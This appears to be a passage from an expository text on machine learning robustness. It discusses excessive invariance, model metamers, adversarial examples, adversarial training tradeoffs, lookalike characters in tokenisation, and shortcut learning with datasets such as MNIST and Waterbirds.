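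Jacobsen and colleagues make this argument with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An invertible network keeps all the information in x, so the information about the label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

The last term is the information zₙ adds about the label once zₛ is known. Training raises I(y; zₛ), and when the logits determine the label, the last term is zero. But zₙ may still predict the label by itself, as shape does in the example. A model that uses only colour fails on a yellow ball, even though shape would have given the right answer. On MNIST, a classifier that used only zₙ, the numbers the network ignored, misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network's own classifier.

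The researchers proposed an alternative, the independence cross-entropy loss. A second classifier learns to predict the label from zₙ, and the network trains to make that classifier fail. Because the network is invertible, it cannot destroy the information about the label, so it has to move that information into zₛ. Another term in the loss pushes zₛ and zₙ toward independence. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if zₙ ends up with no information about the label, zₛ will hold all of it, even after the data change. The proof assumes that the change does not make zₙ more informative. It also excludes cases like the pair of gloves, where one feature becomes useful only in combination with another.

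On MNIST, the new loss left the network's test error at 0.38% and raised the error of a classifier using only zₙ to 27.7%. Recombined images now differed from the original in style but showed the same digit. The separation was still far from complete, since random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

In a harder test, the researchers added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position indicated the correct label, and left it out of the test digits. The new loss reduced the invertible network's error on the test digits from 57.1% with ordinary training to 34.7%. When the background texture indicated the label instead, the new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. Even with the new loss, the network was wrong far more often than on ordinary MNIST, and the researchers tried the loss only on MNIST and these variants.

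### How many directions an encoder ignores

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose an encoder turns them into 768. If we change the photograph by a small amount Δ, the representation changes by approximately JΔ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each pixel value. J has 768 rows and 150,528 columns, so JΔ = 0 is a system of 768 equations in 150,528 unknowns. At least 149,760 independent directions of change satisfy it. To a first approximation, changing the photograph in any of these directions leaves the representation the same. This holds for any smooth encoder with 768 outputs, however it was trained.

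The number of directions an encoder ignores does not show that the ignored differences matter to people. One encoder might average each block of 14 × 14 pixels, leaving a colour thumbnail of 16 × 16 pixels. Another might keep only the 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner. Both keep 768 numbers and ignore 149,760 directions. People could often still tell a lemon from a red ball in the thumbnail, but the corner would usually show only the table. Even a perfect classifier has to ignore nearly every direction, since most small changes to a photograph don't change what it shows.

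Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, examined the image encoder of ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and other kinds of data in one shared space. The encoder is a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and it turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. They computed its Jacobian at a photograph and estimated how fast the representation changed along 10,000 random directions in which the Jacobian predicts no change. It changed about a hundred times more slowly than along ordinary random directions.

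To find pictures with matching representations, the researchers then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of one photograph to reduce the squared distance between its representation and that of a target photograph. In one example, the target showed a boy with a tench, and the starting pictures included a church, golf carts, a cauliflower and a strawberry. The altered pictures looked unchanged, but their representations nearly matched the target's, and ImageBind classified them all as the boy with the tench. The method also worked on several other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin.

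The altered strawberry produced by this search has almost the same representation as the boy with the fish, though the two pictures look completely different. It also looks the same as the original strawberry but has a very different representation. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that such an error can count as excessive invariance or excessive sensitivity, depending on which picture we compare the altered one with.

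The result is weaker evidence about the ignored directions than it first appears, because the search moved along other directions, in which the representation changes about ten thousand times faster. That is why such small changes to the pixels were enough. Salman and colleagues conclude that such models should not be used in critical applications until someone fixes this problem, but their experiments don't measure how often an unaltered photograph would cause one of these errors.

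### Images and sounds made from noise

Feather and colleagues started their search from white noise so that the starting point would not favour any object. A search that starts from a photograph of a strawberry tends to end with something that looks like a strawberry. They recorded a model's representation A of a natural image or sound at one stage, then adjusted the noise by gradient descent until its representation A′ at that stage was almost the same. They minimised ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖ and kept the model's parameters fixed.

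Each step of this procedure moves the input only in directions the model responds to at that point, so noise in the directions it ignores tends to stay. With the thumbnail encoder, for example, the finished picture would have the right average colour in every block but still have noise within each block.

The match was never exact, so the researchers set two conditions for accepting a metamer. On three measures, it had to match the original far better than random pairs of training examples matched each other, and the model had to give it the same label as the original.

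Participants had to identify the metamers rather than judge whether they looked the same as the originals. Judging sameness would be an unfair test of a model that had learned only to name objects, because people can also notice lighting, position and many other things. If a model ignores only what people ignore when they name objects, people should be able to identify its metamers.

For images, participants saw one picture at a time and chose one of 16 categories, so a guess would be right about 6% of the time. The researchers tested five standard networks trained on ImageNet and, in a second experiment, five networks trained on larger collections. People recognised metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition then fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still recognised the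 metamers as accurately as natural pictures. People's wrong answers at the late stages had no detectable pattern, so the metamers did not consistently look like some other object.

For sounds, participants heard a two-second clip and picked out the word in the middle of it from a list of 793. Each of the two models consisted of a fixed simulation of the inner ear and a network trained to recognise words. The result was much the same. Metamers from late stages sounded like noise to people, although the models recognised the right word in them.

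Feather and colleagues then tested whether different training or design would bring the models closer to people. Some models had learned without labels, by giving two crops of the same picture similar representations. Others had trained on photographs repainted in the textures of paintings, which makes a network rely more on shape. Still others had undergone adversarial training, which slightly alters each training example to increase the model's error as much as possible and trains the model to give the right label anyway. The researchers also redesigned a network to reduce aliasing, the false coarse patterns that appear when a network shrinks its internal maps without smoothing them first.

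| Change to the model | How well people recognised its metamers |
|---|---|
| Larger training collections | Still near chance at the last stages |
| Training without labels | Better at middle stages for some models, near chance at the last |
| Repainted photographs | No better |
| Adversarial training | Much better for images and generally better for sounds, but worse than natural inputs |
| Random alterations of the same size | Without the benefit of adversarial training |
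| Less aliasing | Much better at middle stages, little better at the last |

Networks are well known to favour texture over shape, unlike people. Training on the repainted photographs reduced this preference but did not make the metamers any easier to recognise, so the preference cannot be the main reason people fail to recognise them. Resistance to small alterations did not explain the benefit of adversarial training either. Among 25 adversarially trained image models, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

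### Invariances that belong to one model

If a task does not require a feature, many models should ignore it. To test this, Feather and colleagues showed each model's metamers to all the other models of the same kind. Late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 were generally as unrecognisable to other networks as to people. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise. Across model stages, how well people recognised a set of metamers correlated strongly with how well other models did, with a coefficient of at least 0.86 for both images and sounds.

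Much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Many different functions fit the same training data, and each may disregard different things. People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can test them with the same method, which needs access to a system's parameters and internal responses. Feather and colleagues think it unlikely that every recognition system must have these peculiarities to the same degree, since adversarial training and reduced aliasing both made them smaller in networks.

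They suggest another reason why people and models might differ. When the brain recognises a word, it may keep the word and the speaker's voice as separate parts of one representation and use whichever it needs, without merging different inputs at all. Training a model only to name words doesn't require it to keep the voice.

If invariances are peculiar to individual models, an image that matches several models at once should be easier to recognise, because it has to lie in all of their equivalence classes. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by cycling through the models and adjusting a noisy image for ten steps at a time to match each one. They used representations from 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each model, then tested the resulting images on about 25 other models.

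At the 80% stage, other models labelled the metamers correctly 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The rate varied widely between models. Groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, did best. Groups of standard transformers produced metamers that neither looked natural nor kept their labels. Adversarially trained transformers produced metamers that looked natural, but other models often failed to recognise them.

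The improvement supports Feather and colleagues' explanation, but Lukas and colleagues judged the metamers using only other models and nine automatic measures of image quality. Their claim that metamers from convolutional networks are more "human-like" still needs to be tested with people.

### Measuring what people merge

These experiments all start with a model's metamers and then test whether they are also metamers for people or other models. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono et al., 2025) tried to find human metamers more directly, by using people's answers to adjust the images. Each of the eight participants saw a natural picture and an altered version in random order, then saw one of them again and had to say which it was. The program made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The alteration settled near the level at which a person is right about 71%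 of the time.

The program still needed instructions on what to alter. It used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and changed texture statistics at an early, a middle and a late stage. These statistics record how often pairs of features occur together, but not where. Participants looked at a fixed point while the pictures appeared to one side.

Changes to the early-stage statistics had to be larger than changes to the later ones before people noticed them, and Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early features match human vision less well. This is compatible with the finding that people recognise early-stage metamers easily, because the experiments measured different things. Feather and colleagues kept a model's representation fixed and tested whether people could still name the object, while Kamao and colleagues changed the representation and tested whether people could see any difference.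 An early stage can preserve everything people need to name a lemon and also respond to fine texture that people cannot see out of the corner of their eye.

### What artificial inputs can prove

A search can prove that a model treats two particular inputs as identical, or nearly so, but it cannot measure what proportion of the matching inputs would look wrong to people. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, showed how much the answer depends on the search method. By their account, earlier studies had reached conflicting results: a 2019 study by Feather and others found that the later layers of standard networks shared no invariances with people, whereas studies that used other search methods suggested that they did.

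Nanda and colleagues wrote the quantity to be minimised as

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

where g is the model up to some stage, x_t is the target picture, x is the picture being adjusted, and R is an optional extra penalty with strength λ. With no penalty, they asked people whether the finished picture looked more like the target or more like the noise it had started from. For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, people chose the target 5.3% of the time. For an adversarially trained one, they chose it 99.5% of the time. This is an easier question than naming the object in a metamer, which may be why the second figure is so much more favourable than Feather and colleagues' results.

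A penalty on rough, noisy pictures made even the standard network's results resemble the target somewhat, for example in their colours. The researchers then rewarded pictures for looking unlike the target, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. With this reward, even the adversarially trained network produced pictures that looked nothing like the target. Every model they tested treated some inputs as identical that people would consider different, and whether a search found such inputs depended on R, the penalty or reward it used.

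Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing models without any penalty. That seems fair, since a penalty can hide or exaggerate a model's faults, but no search is completely neutral. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a model's metamers evenly, which could distort comparisons between models. A model may also have unrecognisable metamers even if a search finds only recognisable ones.

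Most of these inputs will never occur in nature, so one might reasonably object that a fault that appears only in artificial noise hardly matters. Feather and colleagues note that models trained to recognise objects and words often behave much like people on natural pictures and sounds. A fruit sorter that ignores shape makes no mistakes as long as every yellow object on the belt is a lemon, and calling it inaccurate because someone can make a yellow ball would be misleading.

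Still, the same sorter will fail when a real yellow ball arrives, and nobody could have predicted this from its accuracy on lemons. Such a failure can happen on ordinary inputs. In the experiment with the added pixel, the network misread more than half of the normal handwritten digits it was tested on because it had learned to rely on a pixel that was no longer there. Researchers had added that pixel deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often something similar happens by accident.

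Some uses of a model also create unnatural inputs unintentionally. Feather and colleagues mention systems that use a model to enhance a signal. An engineer who adjusts a recording until a speech model recognises the words with higher confidence is searching over inputs, and the changes may improve the recording for the model while making it worse for a listener.

To find out how often a model merges things that people need to distinguish, researchers have to search natural inputs for pairs that the model represents as nearly the same. The widely used image encoder CLIP, for example, represents some pairs of ordinary photographs this way.

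## Identical to people, different to the model

The altered strawberry that ImageBind classified as a boy with a fish is an example of excessive sensitivity, because the picture still looked like a strawberry. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the usual definition. If a classifier f labels an input x correctly, then x* is an adversarial example when

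f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x* − x‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. For images, researchers most often measure size by the biggest change to any single value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 means no value changes by more than 8.

The definition doesn't mention people. It relies on the assumption that no change within ε alters what the picture shows, which is safe for a small ε but not for a large one.

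### Many tiny changes add up

Suppose a model multiplies each value in a picture by a weight, adds the results to get a score, s = w·x, and answers "lemon" if the score is positive. A picture of 100 × 100 pixels in three colours has 30,000 values. If we change each value xᵢ by a small amount δᵢ, the score changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Now let every δᵢ be 1/255, the smallest step the file can record, and give it the same sign as its weight. No two terms cancel, so with a mean absolute weight of 0.01 the score rises by

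(1/255) × Σ |wᵢ| = (1/255) × 30,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1.2

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a lemon, a rise of 1.2 takes the probability from about 35% to about 65%. Steps of 8/255 raise the score by 9.4, which is enough to take the probability from 1% to 99%.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel and the score typically moves by √30,000 × 0.01/255, or about 0.007, roughly 170 times less than if the changes lined up with the weights. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail on a change that is no larger but lines up with its weights.

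Neural networks are not linear, but for small enough changes to the input, the Jacobian acts as the weights. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2015. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists it as one of several, alongside explanations based on high-dimensional geometry. The sum explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why training would give weight to thousands of details that people ignore.

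### Features that predict the label but escape people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that an adversarial change alters features that people do not notice but that help predict the label in ordinary photographs.

They treat a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

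E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.5. If the worst allowed change lowers the average by 0.1, it is still 0.4 and the feature is robust. If it lowers the average by 1.2, as in the linear example, the average becomes −0.7 and the feature points to the wrong label.

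Ordinary training favors features that predict the label, whether or not they are robust. It does not favor ears and a tail over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts "cat" equally well.

To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled to people. For each picture, they chose a different class, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet.

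| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with target classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks must have learned something from the altered pictures that also holds for real ones, and they could hardly have learned it from the visible content.

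The last row is the most convincing. With random targets, the alteration might add a trace of something visible, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh which found that such leakage can account for a small amount of the accuracy. With fixed targets, learning from the visible content would lower the network's accuracy. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would classify every real dog as a cat and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on something other than the visible content.

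The account also explains why a change designed to fool one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

### Errors that belong to one network

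Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that exploit flaws in one classifier and reflect nothing about the data. They change one network's answer but not the answers of others trained the same way. If they contained useful features, a new network should be able to learn from them, but it can't. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with examples of this kind. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, which is about what guessing would give.

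Ilyas and colleagues accept in a footnote that adversarial examples may also arise in other ways, and they mention Nakkiran's.

Another objection is that the altered pictures record the first network's decisions, so the second network may merely be copying the first. In their response, published with the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues say that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, which rules out copying the parameters. They claim that the second network copies the first one's features instead. Nakkiran's examples support this claim, because those pictures also record the first network's decisions, but a second network can learn nothing useful from them.

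Crawford and colleagues also measured how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting values. They measured how much the average output of these four changed between the original picture and the altered one, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between genuine pictures of the two classes. A ratio near 1 means the alteration changed something the other networks also use, while a ratio near 0 means it exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which the researchers call a bug.

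For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ratio was below 0.1 for 64.3% of the successful examples when each value could change by 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most of the smallest changes that work are therefore bugs, while most of the larger ones involve shared features. Bugs are also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of the examples built to affect only one network returned to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label.

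Some adversarial examples are bugs and others are features, so the dispute over which they are is largely over. Crawford and colleagues also reproduced the original relabelling result, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They separate the two kinds by assuming that networks trained alike use the same features, and they expect a continuous range between them. They worked only with CIFAR-10 and a collection of house numbers, so the proportions may differ for large photographs.

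It is less clear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small pieces of things people do use, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, which a slight change can imitate or erase. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features, arguing that a network should also be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

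Ilyas and colleagues also made a second dataset, meant to contain only robust features. They rebuilt each training picture to match its representation in an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network was right on 42.2% of pictures under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network was right on 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues inspected what the new network responded to and concluded that it had still learned non-robust features from the rebuilt pictures. If they are right, cleaning a dataset cannot determine which features a network will use, because the same pictures support many different sets of features.

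### People respond to the same changes, slightly

The phrase "identical to people" needs care. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether image changes designed for networks also affect people. Asking people for a label wouldn't reveal an effect, because a person who sees a slightly altered photograph of an omelette will still call it an omelette.

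In the fourth experiment, participants instead saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. One version was altered to push networks towards one class, such as "cat", and the other towards a different class, such as "truck". Some participants had to say which version looked more like a cat, even though the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. If people could not register the changes at all, they would pick the "cat" version half the time.

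When pixel values changed by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version matching the class named in the question 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is tiny, but with 389 participants it is very unlikely to be chance, and it grew as the changes became larger. People's answers for the same pair of pictures also depended on which class the question named, so a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture doesn't explain the effect.

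Earlier experiments used images with much more obvious alterations. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to such images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the importance of this result. It found that people's agreement with the machine was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Some participants seem to have made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The fourth experiment of Veerabadran and colleagues is less open to this criticism because both pictures come from the same photograph.

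So an adversarial example and its original need not be metamers for people. Enough of the change gets through the visual system to influence a forced choice. People still give both pictures the same label, and in direct tests with single pictures, participants made few errors even when pixel values had changed by up to 16 steps. "Identical to people" therefore accurately describes how people label the pictures, but only approximately describes what they perceive. People and networks still differ greatly, since the same small change that shifts human choices by two percentage points often reverses a network's answer.

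### Robust over too large a radius

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which tries to make a model give the same answer for every input within some distance of each training example. Tramèr and colleagues show that this can replace excessive sensitivity with excessive invariance, which Jacobsen and colleagues had already found in ordinary networks.

Their argument starts from the measure of distance. They call a measure aligned with human judgement if, for any picture, every picture with the same label is closer to it than every picture with a different label. Simple measures fail this test badly. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is exactly as large a change as adding imperceptible random noise, when size is measured by the square root of the summed squared changes.

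Suppose x is a picture of a lemon, and the nearest picture that people would label differently is x₂, a ball, at a distance of 5. Because the distance measure is misaligned with human perception, another picture, x₁, can be at a distance of 8 and people will still call it a lemon. We then train a model to give the same answer for every picture within a radius ε of x.

No choice of radius rules out both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. If ε is 4, the training does not constrain the answer at x₁, so the model may get that lemon wrong, which would be excessive sensitivity. To cover x₁ we have to raise ε to 8, but the ball at x₂ is then inside the radius as well. A model that meets our requirement must call the ball a lemon, which is excessive invariance.

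A measure of distance that matched human perception would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classifying the pictures. If we had such a measure and one labelled example of each class, we could label any picture correctly by finding the nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. They looked for small changes that turn one digit into another to people, using a program for some digits and an image editor for others, and 40 people labelled the results. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and each could change by up to 0.4. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. The 0.4 limit is generous, since a limit of 0.5 would allow any picture to become a uniform grey square.

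Of the automatically generated examples that people labelled differently after the change, an ordinary network gave the new label to 51%. A network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 gave it to only 16%. Training against larger changes made networks worse on these examples, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

One of the networks was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automatically generated examples, according to the paper's introduction (the detailed results give 63%), and on 12% of the 50 hand-made ones.

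We would expect almost exactly these figures from a network that ignores the changes completely. People switched to a new digit on 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so the old answer was still acceptable on 63% and 12%. The proof behind the guarantee is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, and for many of these pictures the right answer had changed.

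Such a network can still score well on the normal test because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, which leaves features that predict the label without defining it. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, but nobody would define an 8 that way. Also training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary network did.

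This result is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes a model's metamers easier for people to recognise. That finding concerned inner representations and a search that started from noise, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the final label and stayed close to a real digit. A network's inner representations can become more like people's while its labels for images close to a real digit become less like theirs. The evidence for this change in labels comes only from MNIST. The usual limits for photographs, 4/255 or 8/255, are much smaller, although Tramèr and colleagues suspect that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 32/255 are already too invariant.

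### How robust image models are now

Models have become much more robust to small changes, but the problem is not solved. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined four high-performing adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The networks classified 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong standard set of attacks with changes of up to 4/255. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, because a stronger attack might find errors that these miss.

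Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks also separate categories where people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, such as one that the first network labeled "lion" and the second "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures made to divide it from another network, each network matched an individual's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

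The first result is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice, and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. The experiment did show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest, and that one robust network or the other was confidently wrong on pictures people found fairly easy. Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

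Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why the problem persists. For each class, they take the region of all inputs that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions that region extends in. In CIFAR-10, where each picture has 3,072 values, the region for an ordinary network extended in about 3,060 directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in only about 10. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, so a small change to a photograph of a dog is enough to move it into the "cat" region. If this is right, excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity have the same cause. The "cat" region extends in so many directions that it is full of inputs no person would call a cat and lies close to pictures of other things.

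Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250. The correlation fits the explanation, though the measurement method probably strengthens it. The researchers found points in each region by starting from random noise, which already varies in every direction, and adjusting it until the network was confident. If a slight adjustment is enough, almost all of the noise remains and the measured dimension is high. The estimated dimension therefore partly measures how easily the network's answer changes.

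### Text that looks the same

This problem also occurs in text, even without an attacker. Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The tokeniser works from character codes rather than the shapes of letters, and characters with different codes can look the same on a screen.

The Latin letter "e" and the Cyrillic letter "е" look the same in most fonts but have different codes. If somebody types "lemon" with the Cyrillic letter, a reader sees the usual word, but a tokeniser that has a single token for "lemon" must build this version from smaller and rarer pieces. The letter "é" can be one character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. Some characters, such as the zero-width space, are invisible. Texts copied from web pages and scanned documents often contain such variants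 by accident.

When the tokens differ, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that the kind of language model it covers almost certainly gives the two texts different representations. The model may still give the same answers for both. A model trained on enough examples of both spellings of "café" may treat them alike, but it may have learned little about a rare variant.

A designer can remove some of these differences before the model receives the text. Standard rules for normalising text convert both forms of "é" to the same code. They keep Latin and Cyrillic letters separate because they are different letters, and replacing one with the other would damage ordinary Russian text. Some tokenisers go further and convert everything to lower case, which makes "Polish" and "polish" the same word to the model.

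Someone who asks for a summary of a recipe wants the model to treat the two versions of "lemon" as the same word. But a program that checks web addresses for fraud needs to detect differences people can't see, because a false address may differ from a bank's real one by a single Cyrillic letter.

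## Shortcuts and spurious correlations

In most photographs, cows stand on grass and camels stand on sand. A network trained on such photographs can score well by using only the background, but it will label a cow on a beach "camel". The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to be used. The rule "grass means cow" is a shortcut, a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails under other conditions the task was meant to cover.

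A spurious correlation in the data is distinct from a shortcut in the model, because a network can train on data with the correlation and still not use it. Let P be the source of the training data and Q the conditions of intended use. A rule r is a shortcut if its error rate on new examples from P, err_P(r), is low but its error rate under Q, err_Q(r), is high.

Unlike a shortcut, overfitting shows up in an ordinary test on held-out data, because a network that has merely memorised its training photographs fails even on new photographs from P.

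A spurious correlation can arise from confounding, where a third factor causes both the feature and the label. For example, a dry climate both produces sand and suits camels. A spurious correlation can also arise from how the data are selected. In an example from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), a dataset includes only films with many reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and score will be associated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among films in general.

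Underspecification means that several rules fit the training data equally well. If every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, "has a hump" and "is on sand" both separate the animals perfectly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set. The model may learn the intended one, but the data don't guarantee it. According to *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), a model can distinguish the intended feature from the spurious one only if the training set includes examples that break the correlation, such as a cow on a beach.

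### Rules that pass one test and fail the next

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) arranges decision rules in nested sets, with each successive test removing one kind of rule. The largest set contains every possible rule. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also work on new data from the same source. The smallest contains the intended rule, which works under other conditions too.

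| Kind of rule | Training data | New data from the same source | Data from other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, each star was at the top right or bottom left, and each moon was at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A rule based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels would therefore fit the training data. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the class, because it had learned to classify by position.

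The network used position even though it was not an especially simple feature in this task. Neither the object's height in the picture nor its side predicts the label alone, so the pattern is an exclusive-or, as with the pair of gloves. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. Whether a correlation in the data offers a shortcut therefore depends partly on the model.

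A test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. Randomly changing the sizes of the stars and moons would cause a rule that counts white pixels to fail, but a rule based on position would still work if the layout stayed the same.

### How one shortcut produces both gaps

Suppose the animal classifier has only one feature, the background. It then represents a cow on sand and a camel on sand identically, although people see two different animals. This error is called excessive invariance. The classifier also represents the same cow differently on grass and on sand, although people would call it a cow in both places. This second error is called excessive sensitivity. Both occur because the classifier responds only to changes in the background.

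How badly the model fails depends on the test. Suppose the training set has 50 cows and 50 camels, and 95 of the 100 animals stand on their usual ground.

| Test set of 100 pictures | Background rule is right on |
|---|---|
| 95 animals on their usual ground | 95 |
| 50 animals on their usual ground | 50 |
| 5 animals on their usual ground | 5 |

The background rule is the same in all three rows. On pictures like the training set, it scores five points higher than a rule that uses the animal's shape and is right on 90 of 100 pictures whatever the background. A developer who tested only on pictures like the training set would therefore choose the background rule, but it scores 85 points lower than the shape rule when the pairing is reversed.

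Real networks usually combine several features, so they seldom treat a cow and a camel as fully identical. But the background alone can still decide the answer. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that described green hills with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but their answers depend on them much less.

### Birds on the wrong background

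*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces a dataset called Waterbirds to measure this kind of failure. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear on water, and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the smallest of the four groups.

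The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. The researchers report the average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and the accuracy on the worst-performing group. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

Average accuracy hides the failure because rare groups hardly affect it. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the weight in the average, so a 40% error rate on them would lower it by only half a percentage point.

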